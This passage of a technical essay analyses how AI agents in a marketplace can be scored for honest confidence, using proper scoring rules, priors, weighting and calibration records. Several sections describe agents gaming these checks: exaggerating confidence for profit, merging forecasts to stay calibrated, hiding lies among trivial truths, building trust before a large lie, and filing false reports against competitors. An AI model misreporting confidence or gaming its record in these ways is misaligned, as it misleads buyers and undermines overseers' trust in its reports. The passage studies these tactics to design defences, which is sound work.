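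*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines the quadratic score with one point for each correct answer. It proves that this combined reward is highest when a model gives its most probable answer with an honest confidence. The proof doesn't carry over to the logarithmic score, whose unlimited penalties can outweigh any fixed bonus. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 37 percentage points. Training with the combined reward gave an error of 3 points and nearly the same accuracy (62.1% instead of 63.0%). On question sets not used in training, the error was 21 points with the combined reward and 46 with the correctness-only reward.

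These results are more encouraging than those of Wang and colleagues, who found that describing a penalty in the prompt hardly affected stated confidence. They suggest that developers should train agents on the score itself. But a marketplace can't simply copy the bonus for correctness, because a negotiating agent, unlike someone taking an exam, chooses its own claims and could collect a point for every obvious truth about batteries.

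Kramer and Rosenthal (2009), in *A Reputation System for Uncertain Assertions*, solve this by comparing each claim with what the listener already believed. They worked at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organization, and had in mind analysts and informants who attach probabilities to their reports. They set six requirements for the score:

1. Higher confidence earns more if the claim is true and loses more if it is false.
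2. Repeating the listener's prior scores zero, whatever the outcome.
3. The honest probability has a higher expected score than any other.
4. The calculation doesn't use the real probability of the event, since nobody knows it.
5. No single claim can gain or lose an unlimited amount.
6. The wording doesn't matter, so "70% likely to meet the figure" scores the same as "30% likely to miss it".

The plain quadratic score meets all of these except the requirement about the prior. The logarithmic score also breaks the limit on gains and losses. With q for stated confidence and p₀ for the prior, Kramer and Rosenthal arrive at this rule:

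f = 2(1 − p₀)(q − p₀) − (q − p₀)² for a true claim

g = −2p₀(q − p₀) − (q − p₀)² for a false claim

These formulas equal the agent's quadratic score minus the score it would have got by stating the prior, p₀. If the agent believes p and states q, the expected result is (p − p₀)² − (q − p)². The first term measures how much information the agent had for the buyer, and the second measures how far it misstated its belief. If buyers have different thresholds, only those whose thresholds lie between the prior and the stated confidence affect the score, because the claim would change only their decisions.

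Kramer and Rosenthal also considered a rule in which a true claim earns q − p₀. The properness equation then requires a logarithmic penalty for false claims. They rejected this rule because the penalty is unlimited, the wording of a claim affects its score, and the expected score is nearly flat over wide ranges, which makes good and mediocre analysts hard to tell apart. Tan and colleagues tested the version with a prior of zero. They show that it penalizes overstatement more than equal understatement, so a model that is unsure of its own accuracy has reason to understate its confidence. In a marketplace where hedging is already a concern, the quadratic rule is preferable because it treats the two errors equally.

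Kramer and Rosenthal tested how the quadratic rule ranks different kinds of analyst by simulating 500 tosses of weighted coins, with a prior of 50% for heads. An analyst who knew each coin's true probability scored highest, at about 0.083 per toss. One whose estimates had random errors came second, ahead of one who always overestimated heads by 25 percentage points. An analyst who always said 50% scored zero, and one who guessed at random lost about as much as the top analyst gained. This ranking is reassuring, although the simulated analysts had fixed habits and weren't trying to exploit the rule.

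### Where the prior comes from

The rule requires the buyer's prior, and Kramer and Rosenthal use 50% when nobody knows it. A wrong prior changes how much an agent earns but doesn't give it a reason to lie, because the agent can't change the part of the score that depends on the prior once it has made its claim. The platform should therefore record the prior before the claim arrives. Otherwise, the buyer's agent could say it had thought 70% all along, and the seller's agent would get no credit.

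The choice of penalty also affects comparisons between agents. A seller whose buyers already have good information can't change their beliefs much, so it earns a low score even if it is perfectly honest. Kramer and Rosenthal compare a doctor who reads every scan with a colleague who sees only the suspicious ones. The colleague starts from a more informed prior and has less to add. Kramer and Rosenthal suggest dividing each analyst's score by the most that analyst could have earned, but leave open how well this would work.

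Gneiting and Raftery point out that ratios of this kind are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the buyer's prior is 80%, the agent agrees, and the platform divides each claim's score by the maximum for the outcome that occurred. That maximum is 0.04 for a true claim and 0.64 for a false one, so the division magnifies rewards far more than penalties. Honestly reporting 80% earns nothing, while reporting 98% has an expected score of 0.69. If the platform instead divides totals over many claims, the benefit of misreporting fades as the number of claims grows. It would be simpler to compare agents only with others that sell similar goods to similarly informed buyers.

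### The battery claim under this rule

With the buyer's prior at 50%, the seller's agent faces these scores:

| Stated confidence | Score if true | Score if false | Expected score at a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.09 | −0.11 | +0.03 |
| 70% | +0.16 | −0.24 | +0.04 |
| 85% | +0.2275 | −0.4725 | +0.0175 |
| 95% | +0.2475 | −0.6525 | −0.0225 |
| 99% | +0.2499 | −0.7301 | −0.0441 |

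The penalty for a false claim is 0.6525 at 95% confidence, almost six times the 0.11 penalty at 60%. But the agent doesn't gain by lowering its stated confidence to 60%, because it would also earn less whenever the packs passed. It does best by stating 70%, which gives an expected gain of 0.04. Stating 95% gives an expected loss of 0.0225, and the original flat sentence, which the platform treats as 99%, gives a larger one.

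An honest agent still loses 0.24 points of reputation when a claim it made with 70% confidence proves false. But if it makes ten such claims and seven are true, it gains 1.12 and loses 0.72, so its reputation rises by 0.40 despite three errors. A lying agent that thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being true but states 95% confidence expects to lose about 0.61 each time.

An agent that is 70% confident worsens its average score by only 0.01 if it reports 60% or 80% instead. That difference is enough to keep an agent honest if it only maximizes its average score, but it may not be enough if the agent would profit from a sale or tries to avoid a single bad result.

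### What the citizen-report simulation tested

Kramer and Rosenthal tested their system on a simulated city in which residents report fires to the authorities. A fire could stand for anything worth reporting, such as a hidden weapons cache. Residents move around and can report a fire if they come close enough to it, with less certainty the farther away they are. Hostile residents invent fires, sometimes together, so that their reports look like those of several witnesses to a real fire.

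The authorities respond when a resident with a positive reputation reports a fire with a certainty at least 10 points above the prior. When they arrive, they find out whether the fire is real, and everyone who reported it gains or loses reputation under the quadratic rule. Performance is fires put out minus false alarms answered, divided by total fires, so a perfect score is 1.

In the test, 30% of residents were hostile and half of their reports involved collusion. The reputation system cut false alarms by 95% and raised performance from 0.73 to 0.95. This is good evidence that such scores can separate reliable sources from hostile ones, even when the hostile ones collude. An honest resident who made a mistake could also recover by filing accurate reports, which a permanent blacklist would have prevented.

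The simulation is much weaker evidence on whether the rule makes agents honest. The program set each witness's certainty based on distance, so honest residents could not hedge or exaggerate, and they had nothing to sell. The reported results only compare having the system with not having it, so a simple count of true and false reports might have achieved much of the same improvement.

A bad reputation would also be harder to repair in a marketplace. Several residents may report the same fire, so a resident with a bad reputation can regain points when the authorities respond to somebody else's call. But a seller's agent is usually the only source for its claims. If buyers stop dealing with it, no lab tests its goods and it can't show that it has improved. A marketplace would need to give it a way to do so, for example by letting the seller pay for a test before any sale.

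### Weighting scores by harm

Kramer and Rosenthal distinguish sources that try to inflate their scores from malicious ones that want the listener to act on a falsehood. Under a proper rule, a source that wants a higher score gains nothing over the long run by misstating probabilities. A malicious source may accept a loss of reputation in order to deceive, and that loss can be small if all claims have equal weight. Three true claims at 95% confidence add 0.7425 to the score, more than the 0.6525 that one false claim at 95% subtracts. An agent could tell the truth about casings, labels and packaging, then lie about the capacity of an expensive batch.

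They propose requiring a source to provide useful information worth more than the harm its deception could do, and multiplying each score by the importance of the claim. To save work, the platform can set weights for whole classes of claims and use 1 as the default. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues note that for language models, an invented acronym is less harmful than a wrong elevator capacity limit.

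A platform might give capacity claims a weight of 10 and claims about casings a weight of 1. A false capacity claim at 95% would then score −6.525, and a true one 2.475. Multiplying both scores by 10 doesn't change which stated confidence has the highest expected score, so the seller's agent still does best to say 70%. However, *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) points out that adding weights can reverse the ranking of two imperfect forecasters. That is desirable here, since an agent that is careless about capacity should rank below one that is careless about casings.

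Putting extra weight only on false claims, because those do the harm, brings back the incentive to hedge. If the platform doubles the quadratic penalty for false claims and leaves the score for true ones unchanged, an agent that believes a claim is 70% likely to be true gets its best expected score by reporting about 54%. If the platform triples the penalty, the best report is about 44%, which is below the buyer's prior and would make the buyer less confident in a claim that the evidence supports.

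Researchers have made the same mistake. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) recounts that a logarithmic score proposed in 2007 had weights that depended on the outcome, and that later work showed it wasn't proper. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) cites a general result that any proper rule becomes improper when multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome.

The weight must not depend on the stated confidence either. The score already accounts for the greater harm a confident falsehood may do because the buyer relies on it more. The penalty for a false claim is 0.6525 at 95% confidence and 0.11 at 60%. Any further adjustment upsets the balance between reward and penalty.

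Weighting by the size of the final order would do this by accident. Suppose the buyer orders ten times as many packs if it hears 85% or more. The seller's agent expects a score of 0.04 from honestly saying 70%. If it says 85%, its expected score is 0.0175 before weighting, but 0.175 after the larger order multiplies it by ten. The platform would reward it for exaggerating, even before counting the profit on the larger order. To avoid this, the platform should set the weight before the agent speaks, based on the type of claim and the value of the batch on offer.

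A platform can punish confident falsehoods more severely and still use a proper rule. It can weight buyers in proportion to their thresholds, matching the quadratic rule's weight at a threshold of 50%. The penalty for a false claim at 95% then rises from 0.65 to 0.98, while the penalty at 60% rises only from 0.11 to 0.12. To keep the rule proper, the reward for a true claim at 95% must also rise, from 0.25 to 0.33. The seller's agent still does best by stating its actual confidence of 70%.

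## Building a calibration record that is hard to game

A single score can't show whether an agent is honest, so the platform has to keep a calibration record for each agent. The record lists the agent's settled claims, meaning those that somebody has found to be true or false, and the confidence the agent stated for each.

A reasonable way to turn the record into a reputation is to add up an agent's scores from the past year or so, as a compromise between a lifetime total and an average. An honest agent that knows more than its buyers gains on average from every claim, so its total rises. But a lifetime total favours agents that have been trading for years, and a few lies do little damage to a long-established agent's reputation. An average puts old and new agents on the same scale, but it discourages some useful claims. For example, an agent averaging 0.048 per claim would expect to lower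 its average by making the battery claim, which has an expected score of 0.04, even though the buyer would benefit.

Buyers also need to know what "90%" means when a particular agent says it, and for that they need the record itself.

### Calculating calibration and resolution

Suppose the seller's agent has 100 settled claims and has only ever used three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Settled claims | True | Share true |
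|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% |

This agent is well calibrated at 50% and 70%, where the share of its claims that are true matches its stated confidence, but overconfident at 90%. Resolution is how well an agent's stated confidence separates its true claims from its false ones. This agent has some resolution, because its 90% claims prove true more often than its 50% claims.

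The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how both quantities contribute to the quadratic score:

average quadratic loss = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the share true. Only the 90% row has a gap, so the error is 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each row's share true and the overall share of 70%. Here it is 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.012.
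- Uncertainty is the loss from stating the overall share every time, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The agent's average loss is therefore 0.004 − 0.012 + 0.21 = 0.202. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms as differences between scores. If the platform replaced every "90%" in the record with 80%, the loss would fall from 0.202 to 0.198, and that drop of 0.004 is the calibration error. The resolution is 0.012, the difference between 0.198 and 0.21.

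Small samples can make an agent's record look better than it should. If the agent gave every claim a slightly different number, such as 70.1% and then 70.2%, each row of the record would hold one claim and would be either 0% or 100% true, so the agent's resolution would look perfect. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns more generally that a decomposition computed from a sample is too optimistic about the score that recalibration could achieve. The platform should therefore fix a few wide confidence bands in advance.

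### Why good calibration isn't enough

Suppose a second agent states 70% confidence in every claim, and 70 of its 100 claims are true. Its calibration error is zero, which beats the first agent's 0.004. But a buyer who already knows the base rate (the overall share of such claims that are true) learns nothing from the agent's stated confidence, so its resolution is also zero. Its average loss under the quadratic score is 0.21, slightly worse than the first agent's 0.202, so the quadratic score correctly ranks it second even though its calibration error is lower.

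*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a starker example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a quadratic loss of 0 and the second a loss of 0.25. Foster and Hart conclude that anyone testing for expertise should use the quadratic score instead of calibration alone.

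The same fault affects other measures. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that, on every calibration measure known before the one it proposes, stating the base rate gives a lower error than telling the truth. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) cites earlier findings that a forecaster can also lower its error by choosing forecasts according to its past results. The first agent could easily do this. Only 32 of the 40 claims in its 90% row were true. If it misreports the next 40 claims it is certain of as "90%", and all of them are true, the row becomes 72 out of 80, which is exactly 90%.

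An agent may also profit by making its forecasts less informative. Suppose a seller has equal numbers of two kinds of battery batch, one 90% likely to meet the capacity figure and the other 50% likely, and buyers order only if the agent states at least 70% confidence. An honest agent sells half the batches. An agent that says "70%" about all of them sells every batch and is still calibrated, because 70% of its claims prove true. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, prove that a calibration test permits this kind of merging in the long run, since forecasts must be right on average but need not convey everything the forecaster knows. The quadratic score does penalize the merging, with an average loss of 0.21 for the agent that merges its forecasts and 0.17 for the honest agent.

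### Passing the test without knowing anything

In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be. The forecaster needs only the record of its past forecasts and their outcomes.

Suppose an agent's "60%" claims have so far been true more than 60% of the time, and its "70%" claims less than 70% of the time. For its next claim, the agent picks one of those two numbers at random. If the claim proves true, it improves the 70% row if the agent picked 70%, and worsens the 60% row if it picked 60%. If the claim proves false, it worsens the 70% row or improves the 60% row. With suitable odds, the improvements offset the damage whichever way the claim turns out, and with fine enough steps between the numbers, the remaining calibration error becomes as small as the agent likes.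 The choice has to be random because an opponent or an unfavorable sequence of outcomes could defeat a predictable pattern.

Tightening the calibration test doesn't necessarily help. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) notes that Lehrer, and Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, extended the result to a broader class of similar tests. It also describes a fix by Feinberg and Stewart, a cross-calibration test that evaluates several forecasters together by checking outcomes separately for each combination of their forecasts. Suppose an ignorant agent always assigns 70%, while an auditor's model that has read the same documents assigns 50% or 90%. Among the claims where the agent gave 70% and the auditor's model gave 90%, about 90% prove true, which exposes the agent. A forecaster who knows the real probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. When such a forecaster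 is present, an ignorant one can pass only in a set of circumstances that is small in a technical sense.

A platform can also compare forecasters by the probability each gave to the actual results. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) attributes a test of this kind to Al-Najjar and Weinstein. Suppose the auditor says 90% about ten claims, of which nine are true, and 50% about another ten, of which five are true. If the agent says 70% about all 20, these results are nearly eight times as probable under the auditor's forecasts as under the agent's.

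These repairs need a second forecast of the same claim, and a seller's agent is often the only source of forecasts. The buyer's prior can serve as the second forecast, because the platform records it for every claim. Scoring each claim against that prior is already a simple comparative test, and an agent that knows no more than the buyer can't expect to score above zero.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome, and examines when informed forecasters will accept such a contract and uninformed ones will reject it. A marketplace could do something similar by deducting 0.01 from an agent's score for every claim. The seller's agent would still expect to gain 0.03 from saying 70%, while an agent with no information would do better to stay silent. But an honest agent whose belief is within ten points of the prior would also stay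 silent.

### How much evidence the record needs

How soon could a platform tell that an agent saying 90% is right only 80% of the time? Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a calibrated agent and wants an 80% chance of catching the overconfident one. The usual normal approximation gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% chance. The square roots measure how much luck affects the results of a calibrated agent and of an overconfident one. The same formula covers other cases:

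| Stated confidence | Actual share true | Settled claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 253 |
| 90% | 80% | 69 |
| 90% | 70% | 20 |
| 70% | 60% | 136 |

The exact number of claims needed is somewhat higher than 69, and all of them have to come from the 90% band. A platform can therefore catch gross exaggeration quickly but mild exaggeration only slowly. It also shouldn't treat a flag as proof, because testing 1,000 perfectly calibrated agents at this standard will flag about 50 of them.

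Agents with few deals build a record slowly. A seller that settles one 90% claim a month needs almost six years to reach 69 settled claims. Testing more packs from the same batch doesn't help much, because packs refurbished together tend to pass or fail together. A small seller's record can show that it isn't a gross liar, but for a finer judgment, the buyer has to rely on the record of similar agents or pay for a test.

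Model updates make this worse, since the developer will probably replace the model several times in six years. If the platform wipes the record at each update, a seller can escape a bad history by updating, but if it keeps the record unchanged, a careless new model inherits a good model's reputation. The platform could instead give old results less weight and mark which version produced them. It could also show the new model the documents behind old claims, ask how confident it is in each claim, and compare its answers with the known results. This would provide many data points in a day, but the model may have seen some of the results in training, and it might state its confidence differently when it is trying to sell something.

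When many agents run on the same model, their errors are correlated. Suppose 69 sellers each make one claim, and the correlation between any two results is 0.1. The 69 claims then contain about as much information as nine independent ones. If three sellers' agents give a buyer the same capacity figure, they may all be repeating one model's mistake. One advantage of sharing a model is that a new agent can start with the model's pooled record, provided the platform accounts for the different instructions and documents that principals give their agents.

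### Correcting the numbers automatically

Foster and Hart prove that a listener can correct miscalibrated forecasts as results arrive, by replacing each forecast with the share of earlier forecasts at that number that proved true. In the long run, this removes the calibration error from the quadratic loss, even if someone chooses the outcomes to defeat the method. So if 80% of the claims that a seller's agent made with 90% confidence have proved true, the buyer's agent can read its next 90% as 80%. The method can't restore the information lost when an agent states the same confidence for claims that differ in likelihood, which makes this fault, called low resolution, more serious than miscalibration.

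Armstrong (2026) tests a practical version in *MARGIN*. The system divides stated confidence into three bands and tracks each model's recent accuracy and average stated confidence in each band. If a model's stated confidence averages 90% and it is right 60% of the time, the ratio of accuracy to confidence is about 0.67, and the system corrects the next "90%" to about 60%. When a band has few results, the system relies mostly on the model's overall ratio.

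Armstrong first used MARGIN on easier programming problems and then switched to a harder set, BigCodeBench. After the switch, nine models' raw confidence had a calibration error of 67 percentage points. MARGIN reduced the error to 12 to 13 points, lower than five other correction methods did. On a similar switch between sets of exam questions, it reduced the error from 19 points to 3. When the methods started on BigCodeBench with no history, however, four of the five alternatives did better than MARGIN.

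The correction also improved decisions. In a pool of 18 models, those with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate on BigCodeBench. When only one of two models was right, it was the more confident one just 42% of the time. Weighting the models' answers by corrected confidence raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 28%.

MARGIN's memory covers roughly the last 25 results in a band, so older results lose influence quickly. Stretching it to about 200 results raised the error after one switch from 13 points to 47. But 25 results are far fewer than the 69 needed to tell 80% accuracy from 90%. A marketplace could reasonably keep both a short record that adapts quickly and a longer one that can detect mild exaggeration.

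More worrying for markets, MARGIN's calibration error rose by 30 to 34 points when Armstrong updated the record only for the model with the highest corrected confidence on each problem. A marketplace naturally works this way, since buyers test the goods they buy and nobody tests the rest. Random tests of unsold goods might help, though Armstrong did not try anything similar. Armstrong also says the experiments are not evidence about negotiation. The models never learned that a system was correcting them, whereas a seller's agent that knows its "90%" will be read as 80% might start saying 99%. The platform should therefore keep scoring the number the agent stated, so that inflating it still hurts the agent's reputation.

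TrustBench, by Sharma and colleagues, learns a separate curve for each agent and subject. The curve converts stated confidence into expected quality and never falls as confidence rises. The converted confidence alone reduced harmful actions only marginally. Adding checks on citations, timeliness and safety cut them to about 10% to 13% of the original number. When the researchers used one subject's checks on another, harm rates rose by 25% to 35%. Another language model supplied the quality scores, so a marketplace would do better to fit its curves to settled claims. The small effect of confidence alone also suggests that a calibration record should supplement tests of the goods.

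### Getting buyers' agents to use the record

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents benefit from knowing whom to trust. In its system, TASMAN, five agents negotiated over a series of 20 projects, and each deal needed four votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each game, the others updated their trust scores for each participant and carried them into the next game.

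In one updating method, beta reputation, the agent counts good and bad observations of a counterpart, gives older ones less weight, and computes trust as (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2), so a newcomer starts at 0.5. In the main setting, this method ranked the saboteur below every honest agent in about 90% to 95% of assessments. Letting the models choose their own criteria worked better for Gemini-2.5-Flash and worse for Grok-4.1-Fast.

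Accurate trust did not lead to more deals by itself. These are the results for Grok-4.1-Fast with beta reputation in a second setting, which had one hard bargainer and three more accommodating agents:

| What the honest agents received | Games ending in agreement |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores only | 35.5% |
| Trust scores and guidance on using them | 68.5% |
| The same guidance with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
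| The same guidance with random scores | 55.5% |

The guidance raised agreement by 23 points over having no trust scores, while scores without guidance produced no significant improvement in either setting. To check whether the guided agents had just formed better trust scores, Sarker and colleagues gave guided agents the scores from the unguided runs. Agreement still reached 66%, so most of the gain came from using the scores better. Gemini-2.5-Flash benefited less, with no significant change in the main setting, even though it identified the saboteur more accurately.

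The scores measured obstruction, not false claims, so the figures may not carry over. Still, a marketplace shouldn't assume that a buyer's agent will know how to use a reputation score of 0.62. It would be safer to give the agent the corrected probability, such as "this seller's 90% claims have been true 80% of the time", and tell it to use that figure when deciding what to pay.

### Ways to launder a record

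A dishonest agent can hide lies among easy truths. Suppose it states 95% confidence in 95 trivial facts, such as the packs having labels, and in five lies. It is perfectly calibrated, because 95% of its claims are true. If the buyer's prior was 98% for the trivial facts and 50% for the lies, the agent's total score is about −3.5, because the easy truths earn no points. But if the platform had recorded a prior of 50% for every claim, the total would be about +20. Agents can exploit a default prior in this way, so the platform should set priors for routine claims from its own past results.

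An agent can also be honest in small deals and then lie in a large one. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses this pattern in a model where a listener doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy has reason to tell the truth for a while to build the trust that makes a later lie profitable. Weighting claims by the value of the batch helps deter this. If the large batch is worth 100 times as much as a small one, a false capacity claim at 95% lowers the agent's score by 65.25, and the agent needs 264 true claims in small deals to make up the loss. But weighting can't deter a seller who plans to leave the market after the lie. For a deal far larger than any in the seller's record, the buyer should treat the seller almost as a newcomer.

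A seller with a bad record can return under a new name, so if newcomers start at zero, no seller has to keep a negative score for long. The platform could give newcomers very little trust, but this also penalizes every honest newcomer. A better solution is to attach the record to the agent's principal, whose legal identity is harder to replace than a program's name. Newcomers that can't prove who they are could pay for tests of their first few batches.

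Sellers could also run several identities at once and keep the luckiest. An agent that states 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of being right ten times in a row. With ten such agents, the chance that at least one has a perfect record after ten claims is 68%. Keeping a single record for all of a principal's agents prevents this too.

### Penalizing false reports more heavily

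Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied agents that mix true and false reports. The agents competed in simulations of social media marketing, chatbot services and fishing, and could report competitors for breaking rules. Half the agents were bad actors, including some models that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code. The training data didn't mention reporting, but these models still filed many false reports against competitors in the marketing and chatbot simulations.

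The researchers gave each agent a reputation as a reporter. With v valid reports and f false ones, it is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty),

so everyone starts at 2/3. Under the symmetric rule, the penalty is f. Under the asymmetric rule, it is 3f. Under the escalating rule, the first false report adds 3, the second 6 and the third 9. The table gives the number of false reports that an agent can file among 300 without falling below its starting reputation. The last column applies the formula to an honest agent that is wrong 10% of the time:

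| Rule | Share of false reports an agent can sustain | False reports possible among 300 | Long-run reputation of the honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Under 1/3 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Asymmetric | Under 1/7 | 42 | 0.75 |
| Escalating | None | 9 | 0 |

The escalating rule was the most dependable in the simulations. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor, and it beat the symmetric rule in 10. A harsher system, which removed any agent whose report a checker rejected, did best in several settings with openly abusive agents. But it removed good agents that had made mistakes, and in one setting it performed worse than chance.

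For confidence-weighted claims, the last column of the table is a serious problem. Armstrong proves that a running estimate of accuracy is biased whenever failures move it faster than successes. If failures count k times as much, an agent that is right with probability p ends up with a recorded accuracy of

p / (p + k(1 − p)).

Ye and Steinhardt's asymmetric reputation converges to the same value. With k = 3, an agent that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 75% of the time. The seller's agent, making honest claims at 70% confidence, would have a recorded accuracy of 44%.

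The same formula gives the best report when false claims carry k times the quadratic penalty, so tripling that penalty also led to 44%. Under the escalating rule, the multiplier would reach 18 by the sixth false claim, and an agent with a 70% belief would do best to report about 11%. Each honest error therefore makes an already improper penalty worse.

Ye and Steinhardt's reports carry no stated confidence, so their rules can't distinguish a false report made at 60% from one made at 99%. A claims platform can, so it has less need to treat true and false claims asymmetrically. If an agent's record suggests exaggeration, the platform can give its next claims more weight, using the same weight whether they prove true or false. With a weight of 10, a liar that gives a claim a 5% chance but states 95% expects to lose about 6.1 instead of 0.61, while an honest and informed agent still expects to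 gain. An agent might adjust the confidence it states now to influence its later weights, so the platform should change weights slowly and only on the evidence of many claims.

Escalating penalties still suit fabrication that the platform can prove, such as citing a lab report that doesn't exist, because honest agents make mistakes but have no need to invent a report.

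## Setting the stakes when an agent profits from being believed

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for an agent that cares only about its score, but a negotiating agent also cares about the deal. If the buyer pays more for battery packs that seem more likely to meet the capacity figure, the seller's agent earns more by conveying more confidence, whether or not the packs justify it. What the agent gains from being believed, apart from its score, is its outside stake.

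### How far the stake moves the stated number

Suppose the buyer takes stated confidence at face value and pays $100 more for each percentage point. Going from 0% to 100% would then add v = $10,000 to the price. Suppose also that one full unit of quadratic score is worth L dollars to the seller, through fines or lost business. An agent that believes p and states q expects

vq − L(q − p)²

plus amounts that its statement can't change. The slope of this expression is v − 2L(q − p), which is zero when

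q = p + v/(2L).

The agent therefore overstates its confidence by v/(2L), which is above zero however large L is. A small enough exaggeration is always profitable because the expected score is flat at the honest report. With L at $100,000, overstating by one percentage point costs the seller's agent $10 in expected score and adds $100 to the price.

The table shows the best report for an agent that is 70% confident in a claim, and what the agent loses if the claim proves false. The last column uses the version of the quadratic score that compares the claim with the buyer's prior of 50%.

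| L | Best report | Loss if false, plain quadratic score | Loss if false, measured from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100% | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| $20,000 | 95% | $18,050 | $13,050 |
| $50,000 | 80% | $32,000 | $19,500 |
| $100,000 | 75% | $56,250 | $31,250 |
| $500,000 | 71% | $252,050 | $127,050 |

To keep the exaggeration to 5 points, the platform has to put $56,250 at risk under the plain score, or $31,250 under the version with the prior. But raising the buyer's confidence from 50% to 75% adds only $2,500 to the price, and raising it to 100% would add $5,000.

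Stakes this large are hard to impose. A seller that expects to earn $20,000 from all its future business can't lose $31,250 in reputation, so it would have to leave a deposit. If the platform paid the scores in cash, it would owe $16,000 for each true claim stated at 70%. It would owe $4,000 on average for each honest 70% claim, twice what the claim adds to the price. Because the exaggeration depends on the ratio of v to L, the platform also has to raise L in step with the value of the batch, or a penalty that prevents exaggeration on small orders will do little to prevent it on large ones.

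Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) derive a general version of the formula in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*. When the stake is small, the exaggeration is roughly the slope of the outside gain divided by the curvature of the expected score, which measures how quickly the score worsens as the report moves away from the truth. Under the logarithmic score, the exaggeration is about p(1 − p)v/L. With L at $100,000, the agent would overstate a 70% belief by about 2 points and a 99% belief by about 0.1 points. The logarithmic rule controls exaggeration near certainty much better, but its penalties are unlimited, as described earlier.

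### When the buyer can subtract the exaggeration

If the buyer knows v and L, it can read "75%" as 70%. Lovén and Tarkoma show that under a quadratic score with a steadily rising gain, every report differs from the agent's belief by the same amount, so a single published constant corrects everyone's reports. The correction also gives the agent no reason to exaggerate more. Once the buyer subtracts 5 points, an extra point of stated confidence still adds $100 to the price, so the agent's best report is still 75%.

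The correction does penalize honest agents. An agent that truthfully says 70% now sounds like one that believes 65%, and its principal loses $500 on the price. A marketplace that relies on this correction in effect requires every agent to exaggerate by the standard amount, and agents trained to report truthfully will do badly in it.

Subtracting the shift also fails near certainty, because no agent can state more than 100%. With a 5-point shift, agents that are 95%, 97% and 99.9% confident all say "100%", and the buyer can't tell them apart. With L at $25,000, the shift is 20 points, so every agent that is more than 80% confident says "100%". These differences in confidence may be the most important ones for a claim about fire safety.

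The more common obstacle is that v is private. Suppose two sellers both say 75%. One earns $100 per point and believes 70%. The other must clear its warehouse by Friday, so it values each point at $300, and it believes 60%. The buyer cannot tell them apart by the stated number. It could try to learn each seller's usual exaggeration from its calibration record, but distinguishing a true rate of 70% from a stated 75% takes about 480 settled claims under the approximation used for calibration records. Lovén and Tarkoma note that the evidence needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so an exaggeration half as large takes four times as many claims to detect. If a seller's stake changes from deal to deal, its exaggeration changes too, and the buyer has no stable figure to learn.

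### When the buyer only decides whether to order

Many buyers order if the claim seems likely enough and walk away if it doesn't, rather than paying more for each added percentage point of confidence. Lovén and Tarkoma study this kind of yes-or-no decision, with an AI agent that asks for permission to act and an overseer who grants or refuses it.

Suppose the buyer breaks even when the claim is 60% likely to be true, an order is worth $4,000 to the seller, and L is $100,000. If the buyer orders whenever the seller's agent says at least 60%, agents with beliefs as low as 40% will say 60%, because overstating by 20 points costs $4,000 in expected score. The buyer should instead set its threshold at 80%, 20 points above break-even. An agent that believes 70% will then say 80%, losing $1,000 in expected score to win an order worth $4,000. An agent that believes 55% would lose $6,250 by saying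 80%, so it reports truthfully and gets no order. The buyer therefore orders exactly when the agent believes the claim is at least 60% likely to be true.

To find this bar, the buyer needs to know its own break-even point, the scoring rule and the ratio of the order's value to L, but not how beliefs vary across sellers. However, every agent with a belief between 60% and 80% now says exactly 80%, and no later correction can tell them apart. This doesn't harm a buyer that only wanted a yes or no, but it does harm anyone else who uses the number, including later buyers who consult the seller's calibration record.

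No bar works if the order is too valuable. Overstating from 60% to 100% costs $16,000, so if an order is worth $32,000, sellers well below the break-even will claim certainty. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the overseer can respond by granting permission only some of the time. Here the buyer would order from a random half of the sellers that say 100%, which halves the expected prize to $16,000 and deters the weaker sellers again. However, the buyer also loses half of its good deals.

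### Charging the seller for being believed

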